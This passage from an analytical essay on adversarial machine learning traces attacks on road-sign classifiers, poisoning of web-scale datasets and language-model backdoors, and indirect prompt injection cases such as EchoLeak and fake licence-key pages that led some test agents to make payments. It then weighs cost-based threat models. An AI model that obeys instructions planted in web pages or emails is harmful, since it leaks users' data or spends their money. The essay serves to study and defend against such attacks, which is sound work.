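Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to real road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed a design for black and white stickers on a stop sign, using photographs taken under varied conditions together with artificial changes of brightness and position. They shaped the stickers like graffiti, which people tend to ignore, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

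In the laboratory, one set of stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

No car used this classifier, however. Eykholt and colleagues had built it and knew its parameters, and they cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate fell to 70%, although the classifier still gave some wrong label 90% of the time.

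The next dispute was about the cropping. A *classifier* labels a picture that has already been cropped, while a *detector* must first find the sign in the whole scene. In October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the images and videos of the stickered signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. A detector seldom frames a sign exactly, so the pattern shifts within the frame, and Lu and colleagues thought this might disrupt the attack. They said they knew of no physical object that fooled a detector, but did not claim that one was impossible.

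Two months later, three of the same four researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which averaged the attack over frames from twelve videos of a camera approaching stop signs. The resulting patterns fooled one detector and carried over to the other, but the changes were large and obvious. Of three patterns that worked reliably when added to videos by computer, two fooled the detector only occasionally once printed and stuck to a real sign. The third and most extreme did better, perhaps partly because a tree behind the sign gave poor contrast. The original claim was therefore wrong as a general statement, but right that small, inconspicuous changes would not easily keep working as a car drove past the sign.

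*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, without access to the recognition model. Five years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), trying published attacks on four car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They estimated that their tests represented about a third of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They calculated the adversarial patterns on public models and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars.

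Wang and colleagues found that 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an attack could be completely reliable against a particular function of a particular car. Wang and colleagues did not name the cars.

They think that one reason for the failures may be how these cars remember signs. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed that place. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

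pⁿ.

With p = 0.85 and n = 10, this is only about 20%. Making a false sign appear is much easier because the attack has to work only once. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 65% even with p = 0.1 and n = 10. The true figures would be less extreme, because neighbouring video frames look alike and the moments are therefore not really independent. But when Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

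The attack by Eykholt and colleagues caused the sign to be misread in 84.8% of video frames. They expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case that rate would easily be enough. But if the car remembers signs, a few correctly read frames might defeat the attack.

None of these papers documents a malicious attack on a vehicle. At most, they document demonstrations by researchers on cars that people can buy. Apruzzese and colleagues found no malicious attacks on vehicles in their incident search either, but the search dates from 2023, and an investigator who saw stickers on a sign might take them for ordinary vandalism.

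### Poisoned training data

Research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already change part of the training data, and asked how much damage he could do and how to stop him. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how he would get his data in, a question this research had skipped. They thought the omission might explain why they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, meaning one with up to billions of samples that software has collected from the internet.

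Their first method exploits the fact that many image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures themselves, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, so anyone who wants to train a model downloads them from those addresses. Some of the domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can supply any pictures they like to everyone who later downloads the collection.

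To measure the risk, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. They ranked those by images per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets and as much as 0.79% of one.

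Earlier experiments had found that poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack. In those experiments, though, the attacker could change the captions as well as the pictures, while someone who buys a domain can change only the pictures. The $60 therefore covers getting into the dataset but may not be enough for a successful attack.

The second method alters text from Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles that developers use for training. Editors remove vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random time would probably miss the copy. But the copying program goes through the articles in a known order, and an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a particular one. If the attacker changes an article at 14:03, the program copies it at 14:05, and an editor corrects it at 14:07, the false text stays in the copy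 permanently.

Both weaknesses are fairly easy to fix. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture (a short code that changes if the file does), so users can detect a substitution. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or wait for editors to correct recent changes. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the hash check. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized.

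It was still unclear how much data an attacker needs, especially for language models. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training text. On that assumption, a larger dataset offers some protection, because the attacker must add more text to reach the same percentage. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text that included malicious documents.

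In experiments, planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset, so adding clean data does not dilute the poison in the way researchers had assumed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Those million tokens are 0.017% of the smallest dataset but only 0.0004% of the largest. If the attacker always needed 0.017%, he would have to write about 43,000 documents for the largest dataset instead of 1,000.

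Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In smaller experiments, they also varied the proportion of poisoned text and how it was distributed through the training data. They conclude only that backdoors "may be easier" to plant in large models than people had believed. The conclusion is an extrapolation for models with more than 13 billion parameters. Because the researchers put the poisoned text into the data themselves, the experiments do not show whether an outsider's documents would get past a company's filters.

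Together the two studies remove most of the original doubt. An outsider can get data into some large collections and may need surprisingly little of it. But both studies are proofs of concept, and neither reports a malicious attack or an outsider poisoning a commercial model. Their results also cannot be combined directly, because the $60 price is for images and the near-constant number of poisoned samples is for text. The Wikipedia method would be the more natural way to poison a language model.

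### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant reads for someone else. People mostly doubted that anyone would use it. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in February 2023, and Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, says that the security community then spent two years calling it theoretical. An attacker has little to gain from an assistant that can only summarise a page, but more from one that can also read private files, send messages or spend money.

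EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became known in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The security blog Hive Security describes an attack that begins with an email containing hidden instructions. The employee who receives it does not have to open it. When Copilot goes through the mailbox to write a summary, it reads the instructions, collects files from the company's storage and sends them to the attacker. According to the blog, this was the first demonstration of a prompt injection on a production AI system that required no click from the victim, and it scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale.

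Hive Security cites the case as a sign that prompt injection has moved on to "real data exfiltration". This is an overstatement, because the case was a demonstration, not a known theft.

Evidence of actual attempts came in 2026, when Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for hidden or planted instructions to AI systems. Most came from individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some were malicious, and the number of these rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A few told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers saw no sign of attackers using the more advanced published methods at scale, but expected attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated.

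The 32% figure is a relative increase, so a rise from 50 pages to 66 would give the same figure as a rise from 50,000 to 66,000. It is based on published instructions, whether or not any assistant obeyed them. The true number of attempts may well be higher, because the archive leaves out the major social media sites.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes ten sets of hidden instructions found on live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access paid services. Attackers often hide such text from human visitors by making it tiny or almost transparent.

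Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, however, and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. That is plausible, but shared wording is weak evidence of organisation because people also copy text from one another.

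Zscaler, another security company, reported two campaigns in the summer of 2026. In one, attackers used a website that imitated a software library's documentation to tell AI agents (assistants that can act on their own) that they had to buy a licence key for about $3 to fix an error. The site directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative one.

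Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in an isolated environment with 26 language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that four of the 26 made the fraudulent payment. According to Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, the four included two of Meta's Llama models.

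Four of the 26 models paid, or about 15%, but the share among agents in use may differ because people use some models far more than others and the outcome also depends on the system around the model. An agent whose owner must approve every payment might lose nothing, even if the model is easily deceived. The test does show that a real attacker's page, not just one written by researchers, could get some models to pay.

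It is less clear whether anyone lost money this way. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns, but its summary is AI-generated and the details in SC Media's report do not support it. Investigators found that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the website requested. The money may have come from human developers, whom the same site also tried to cheat, or from some unrelated fraud. A Zscaler director suspected that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Losses this small would also be easy to overlook.

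Security companies have been quick to say that indirect injection attacks are already happening. Freestone writes that attackers now use the method against production AI systems, a stronger claim than Google's finding of mostly pranks and experiments. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, included "Observed in the Wild" in the full title of *Fooling AI Agents*. In August 2026 Gibney called indirect injection a "field-deployed threat" in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, but the post reports Forcepoint's laboratory test of a single email summariser without safeguards. None of these reports confirms that an AI agent's owner lost money to such an attack.

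### Why the three histories went differently

| | Altered road signs | Web-scale poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | A sign, and a model similar enough to the car's to calculate the change | A web address or article that a developer will collect | A page or email that an assistant will read |
| Cost | Printing, plus considerable expertise | $60 for 0.01% of one image collection; more for a working attack | Little more than writing and publishing text |
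| Likely motive | Sabotage; no obvious profit | Sabotage or a hidden backdoor, with a delayed and uncertain benefit | Money or stolen data |
| What the target can do | Show the driver a sign or, in some cars, act on it | Whatever people later use the trained model for | Summarise, send files or make payments, depending on its permissions |
| Furthest stage documented | Demonstrations on commercial cars | Weaknesses found in published datasets; backdoors in researchers' own models | Malicious attempts on live websites |

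Researchers removed the technical doubts about road signs and poisoning by finding better methods, though these studies give no sign that criminals went on to use them. The basic method of prompt injection had worked since 2022 and needed no mathematics. The doubt about it faded instead because companies gave assistants access to files and payments. Sewani likewise says that the impact "scales with AI privilege". Anyone who judged the attack harmless in 2023 because assistants could do little then would have had to reconsider each time a company added a permission.

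Cost alone does not explain the difference, since a criminal can easily afford sixty dollars or a set of stickers. But someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can simply take it down, and someone who poisons a dataset must wait for a developer to train a model on it and then find a way to profit. A false licence key can bring in three dollars the same day, from any number of agents. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that phishers also preferred simple methods with a direct return.

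Part of the difference may be that some attacks are easier to observe than others. Google can search an archive of the web for planted instructions, but nobody can search the world's road signs for stickers designed to fool a classifier, and a backdoor in a model may go unnoticed until someone triggers it. Prompt injection's lead over the other two may therefore be smaller than it looks.

These three cases are also unusually well documented, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks first thought impractical become practical. Researchers seldom document the history of an attack that never leaves the laboratory. For example, gradient attacks on intrusion detectors still have no observed malicious use after years of research. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the attacks that researchers considered impractical at some date, including the forgotten ones, and find out what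 became of each.

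## How much weight an impractical attack deserves

Deciding whether to study an attack is separate from deciding whether to defend against it, though arguments about impractical attacks often conflate the two. Studying an attack takes some researchers' time, whereas defending against it may reduce the accuracy of a company's model across all its inputs, even if nobody ever attacks it.

### Reasons to take such attacks seriously

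In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing models against an adversary. One is security, since people will attack a system if they gain from its mistakes. They admit this reason is weaker for attacks on road signs, because few people stand to make money by harming self-driving cars.

Their next reason applies even without a real attacker. A self-driving car will meet combinations of rain, glare and dirt that nobody thought to test. If a capable opponent tries to make the car's vision fail and cannot, chance conditions are unlikely to make it fail either. But if the opponent succeeds, we still do not know how often the same failure would happen by chance. The handwritten digits described earlier were still recognized under random noise far larger than the calculated changes that caused them to be misread.

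The last reason is scientific. On some tasks a model is more accurate than people, yet a small perturbation can reduce it to guessing, which suggests that it reaches its answers differently. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, agree that this research addresses a fundamental question about what models learn and why. They attribute the failures to ordinary models' reliance on weak correlations, such as those spammers exploit by adding harmless words to their messages. A robust model loses some accuracy because it gives up this evidence.

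An impractical attack may also become practical later, because attack methods improve, as they did for altered objects, and systems can gain new powers after release, as email assistants did. Raff and colleagues accept a version of this argument too. They write that if a company strengthens only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so robustness belongs in the company's long-term plans.

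### MD5 and the Flame malware

The best-known precedent comes from cryptography. MD5, a hash function designed in 1991, gives every file a 128-bit code, called its hash. To sign a file digitally, a person signs its hash, so the signature is also valid for any other file with the same hash. Cryptographers call such a match a *collision*.

In August 2004, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2004), in *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD*, announced the first collisions for the full MD5 function. According to Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, nobody could think of a convincing way to abuse them. The colliding files had the form

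P‖C‖S and P‖C′‖S,

where ‖ means "followed by". They were identical except for C and C′, two blocks of random-looking data. A forger wants one harmless document and one harmful one, so two documents that differ only in gibberish are of little use to him.

Later researchers removed this restriction. In a *chosen-prefix* attack, the attacker picks two different beginnings, P and P′, and calculates blocks C and C′ that make P‖C‖S and P′‖C′‖S collide. The attacker can hide these meaningless blocks somewhere inconspicuous. In 2008 a team that included Stevens used this method to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, one of the organisations that browsers trust to vouch for websites.

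Flame, an espionage program discovered in May 2012, spread partly by posing as a Windows security update with a valid signature. Its makers had got Microsoft to sign an innocent-looking certificate with the same MD5 hash as a malicious one. Microsoft knew MD5 was weak and had been moving new signatures to better hash functions since at least 2008. But as Stevens explains in *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Microsoft had overlooked one licensing service.

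Fillinger and Stevens put the gap between the first collisions and this exploit at eight years, counting to the discovery of Flame, which had been active since at least 2010.

The cost would have ruled out most criminals. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each collision took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, or three days on about 560 cores. The attackers probably needed many collisions, because they had to hit a one-millisecond window to get the right certificate signed. Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says* reports an estimate by Sotirov, of the security company Trail of Bits, that the 2008 forgery would have cost about $20,000 in rented computing and Flame's 10 to 100 times as much, or $200,000 to $2 million. Reports have attributed Flame to one or more governments, which could afford it.

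Published research gave the attackers a starting point, if not a finished tool. Flame's method built on the technique behind the 2004 collisions, but it differed from the one that Stevens and his colleagues published in June 2009, and eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* quotes Stevens as saying that Flame's makers may have begun work on it before then. CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, said that the design had required world-class cryptanalysis. He and Fillinger later found that it needed about 27 times as much computing as the best published method.

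### Where the comparison with machine learning fails

The MD5 case shows that being unable to think of a use for an attack is a poor reason to keep a weak component when a better one is available. More secure hash functions, including SHA-2, could do the same job, although switching cost money and old signatures had to remain valid. A company worried about its image classifier has no such replacement, because the best defended models for small images still fail on more than a quarter of them under attack.

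A hash function also has a much clearer standard to meet. Nobody should be able to find a collision with much less work than brute force, so a single practical method is enough to show that the function is broken. A classifier makes mistakes even without an attacker, so one more mistake tells us little about it. We also need to know how easily an attacker can cause the mistake and what the consequences are.

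MD5 is the same function on every computer, so a collision found on one works on all of them, and every version of Windows accepted Flame's signature. Machine learning models differ from one another, and attacks transfer between them unreliably. An attack on a model is more like an MD5 collision when many companies build on the same public model.

Forged signatures are also easier to recognise. Stevens devised a test that can tell from a single file whether it was made with a known type of collision attack. He estimates the chance of a false alarm at about 222 × 2⁻¹²⁸. The test revealed that Flame used a new variant. Nothing comparable exists for adversarial examples, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined.

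People cite MD5 because attacks on it eventually became practical, so, like the three histories above, it cannot show how often impractical attacks become practical.

### The games that no attacker plays

Gilmer and colleagues make the best-known case against giving impractical attacks much weight. They criticise only papers that propose defences against small perturbations and justify them on security grounds. They count well over fifty such papers with nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow these rules, which they call "toy games", and found none.

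They then examined the scenarios these papers use as motivation and asked what someone with the stated goal would actually do. Raff and colleagues later asked the same question about other attacks.

| Scenario | Easier way to the same end | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly altered stop sign | Knock the sign over or put a bag on it | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Altered licence plate that a traffic camera misreads | Obscure the plate, which also defeats the person who reviews the photograph | Gilmer and colleagues |
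| Altered cheque that a machine reads as a larger sum | Ordinary forgery, which may also get past a bank teller | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Glasses that fool a face check at a guarded door | A good disguise, which fools the guard too | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Altered medical scan that changes a diagnosis | Change the patient's record | Raff and colleagues |
| Malware optimised against a detector | Standard tools that disguise a file's contents | Raff and colleagues |

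Knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. The designers of a self-driving car must therefore make it safe when a sign is missing or misleading, whether or not there is an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a car is safer with a model that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

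They make the same point with what they call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, the error rate was 7% without adversarial training and 17% with it, so an attacker trying random images would need about 14 attempts on average against the undefended model and about 6 against the defended one. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, have carried out something like this attack for fun, fooling the app with pictures such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

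### What a defence costs

Training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, according to Raff and colleagues. A company that retrains its model every three months needs this extra computing each time. Robust training also lowers accuracy, and their break-even rule, described earlier, allows very little loss of accuracy when attacks are rare.

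Other measures may be a better use of the money. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reported that a Microsoft team attacked the company's own machine learning systems and found that access control and permissions were still the most important protection. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet almost 90% of organisations in a survey said that they were not equipped to protect their models. Such organisations need basic security before they need robust models, though the survey does not show that the papers were useless.

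In a section of his own in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. He thinks that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An attacker using the fast gradient sign method can find an error in most undefended models right away, while one who submits ordinary pictures has to wait for an error to occur. Goodfellow wants designers to estimate how often attackers will be present, because he considers "never" too optimistic and "always" too pessimistic.

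Suppose a defence gains G in accuracy on attacked inputs and loses H on ordinary ones, and a share p of inputs are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the defence is worth having when

p × G > (1 − p) × H.

Goodfellow describes a defended model that is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold implies that the gain on attacked inputs is about 13 times the loss on ordinary ones. The threshold is probably too low, because measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness. If a better attack halved the gain, the threshold would rise to about 13%. Few systems face attackers that often, though a spam filter may.

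### How each side answers the other

Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes does not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This is correct if the realistic attacker can use every input available to the laboratory attacker, because any attack that succeeds in the laboratory is then also available in reality.

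But a real attacker may be able to repaint a whole sign and still be unable to control each pixel that a camera records. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, printing and photographing the images destroyed many of the finest changes. The attacker may also lack the model's parameters. The reply therefore works best for image files that he uploads directly, and even then only if he can find the harmful change.

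Another defence of the small-change problem is that its simplicity was deliberate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues answered in 2018 that the best defences were essentially trained on the measure itself and seemed not to protect against other kinds of change. This is a serious objection to the claim that the work improves security, but less serious if the work is treated as basic research, which Goodfellow thinks may help security later.

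The argument that attackers have easier options also has limits. Anyone can see that a stop sign has fallen, and someone will put it back up, while a few stickers may stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack can last longer or be easier to deny, but call this an advantage for the attacker rather than a requirement. Easier options can also disappear. If a bank makes forgery harder, the altered cheque may become the next best option. Raff and colleagues concede this long-term risk, and it is a reason to keep studying such attacks before anyone uses them.

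The case against giving weight to impractical attacks is therefore strongest as a reason not to spend money on defences now. It is a much weaker reason to stop the research, which even Raff and colleagues call scientifically important. But researchers who justify their work by its security benefits should explain who would carry out the attack.

### Three proposals for choosing problems

Gilmer and colleagues say that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face those rules. A rough sketch is enough, though a test on a real system is better. They praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling suspicious words and built a filter to withstand it. The filter still made mistakes, but it addressed a tactic spammers were actually using.

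The demand is modest, but the MD5 collisions of 2004 might not have met it, since nobody then had a convincing attack scenario. Gilmer and colleagues do leave room for such work. They want researchers to consider hypothetical future threats, and they welcome studies of small perturbations that do not claim to be about security. The 2004 collisions would have been worth publishing as a discovery about MD5 even without any connection to forgery.

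Apruzzese and colleagues propose threat models based on cost. They assume that any attack will succeed if the attacker has enough resources, so a defence can only make it more costly. Attackers will choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal, and developers will ignore attacks that are unlikely to happen. A threat model should therefore state what an attack costs, including people's time as well as queries and computing.

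They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This can be reconciled with Carlini and colleagues' rejection of tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. A filter that catches blurred logos saves money as long as phishers keep blurring them, but its designer should not call it robust, because the phishers may learn what it detects.

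In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had any real attacks yet. He judged examples by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. Several failed at least one of these tests. He said researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack and defend real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers.

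Carlini's reason was as much scientific as practical. Someone attacking a content filter may have few queries and may not know the model's architecture or how the system preprocesses images. Someone attacking a malware detector may have almost no queries, and the usual measures of a small change are irrelevant. Existing methods may fail under these conditions, and researchers would then learn what they still do not understand. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers more access by offering rewards for reported flaws, publishing outlines of their systems and making joint research easier to arrange.

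### When an attempt pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how a cost-based threat model works. Let V be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, s the share of attempts that succeed, and c the cost of an attempt. An attempt pays on average if

s × V > c.

Suppose a success is worth $50 and 5% of attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth $2.50 on average. If each attempt takes a specialist fifteen minutes and costs $20, the attacker loses $17.50 per attempt. If a program can do the same work for $0.10, the attacker gains $2.40. The method and the success rate are the same in both cases, so readers of a paper that reports only the success rate cannot judge whether anyone would use the attack.

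The danger from an attack doesn't grow smoothly as its cost falls. If each attempt earns an attacker between $2 and $3, a fall in cost from $20 to $3 changes nothing for an attacker who wants a profit, but a further fall to $2 makes every attempt worthwhile. A company might therefore see no attacks for years and then many, although the cost had been falling all along.

Someone also has to build the program. If that costs $12,000 and each attempt makes a profit of $2.40, the attacker needs 5,000 attempts to recover the money. Sharing or selling the program spreads the expense over many attackers.

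AI tools that write and test code could reduce both costs by doing some of the work that would otherwise need a specialist. Raff and colleagues trace much of the concern about adversarial attacks to the possibility of automating the search for weaknesses. To find out how much labour AI tools save, researchers would have to compare the hours and success rates of people carrying out the same attack with and without them. Earlier papers provide little basis for comparison, because the ones Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed did not measure human effort. Even a tool that halves the hours may not change the number of attacks. In the example, it would reduce the cost from $20 to $10, which is still four times what an attempt is worth.

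### What the calculation leaves out

The attacker may have a better option. If blurring a logo earns him $3 per attempt, he has no reason to spend his time on a method that earns $2.40, unless programs do all the work and he can run both. The calculation also leaves out the risk of prison and treats s as constant. A company may close his account after a few failures, or he may learn from them and succeed more often.

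Some attackers do not want money. A government may pay for intelligence, a stalker may want to find someone, and a vandal may enjoy the result. V can still represent what success is worth to them, but there is no market price to measure it by. A threat model based only on profit would have ruled out Flame's forged signature, which cost at least $200,000 by Sotirov's estimate and may have earned nothing.

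The largest omission is the harm to the victim, which may be far greater than the attacker's gain. Raff and colleagues' break-even rule can include it. Suppose an error caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary error. With A as the ordinary model's accuracy and p as the share of inputs that are attacks, their equation shows that a robust model is worth having if it gives up less accuracy than

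z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

Suppose a model is 95% accurate and one in every 10,000 of its inputs is an attack. If all errors do equal harm, the company should give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy for a defence. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the company can justify giving up as much as 8.6 points. These figures leave out the cost of training and again assume, generously, that attackers have no special advantage against the robust model. Rare attacks can therefore justify a large loss of accuracy if the harm is severe enough, so Raff and colleagues say that the organisations that should worry first are governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

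Estimating p is hardest when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 predictions involved an attack, a company using the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would have to examine about 30,000 predictions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack, and its staff would still have to recognise it.
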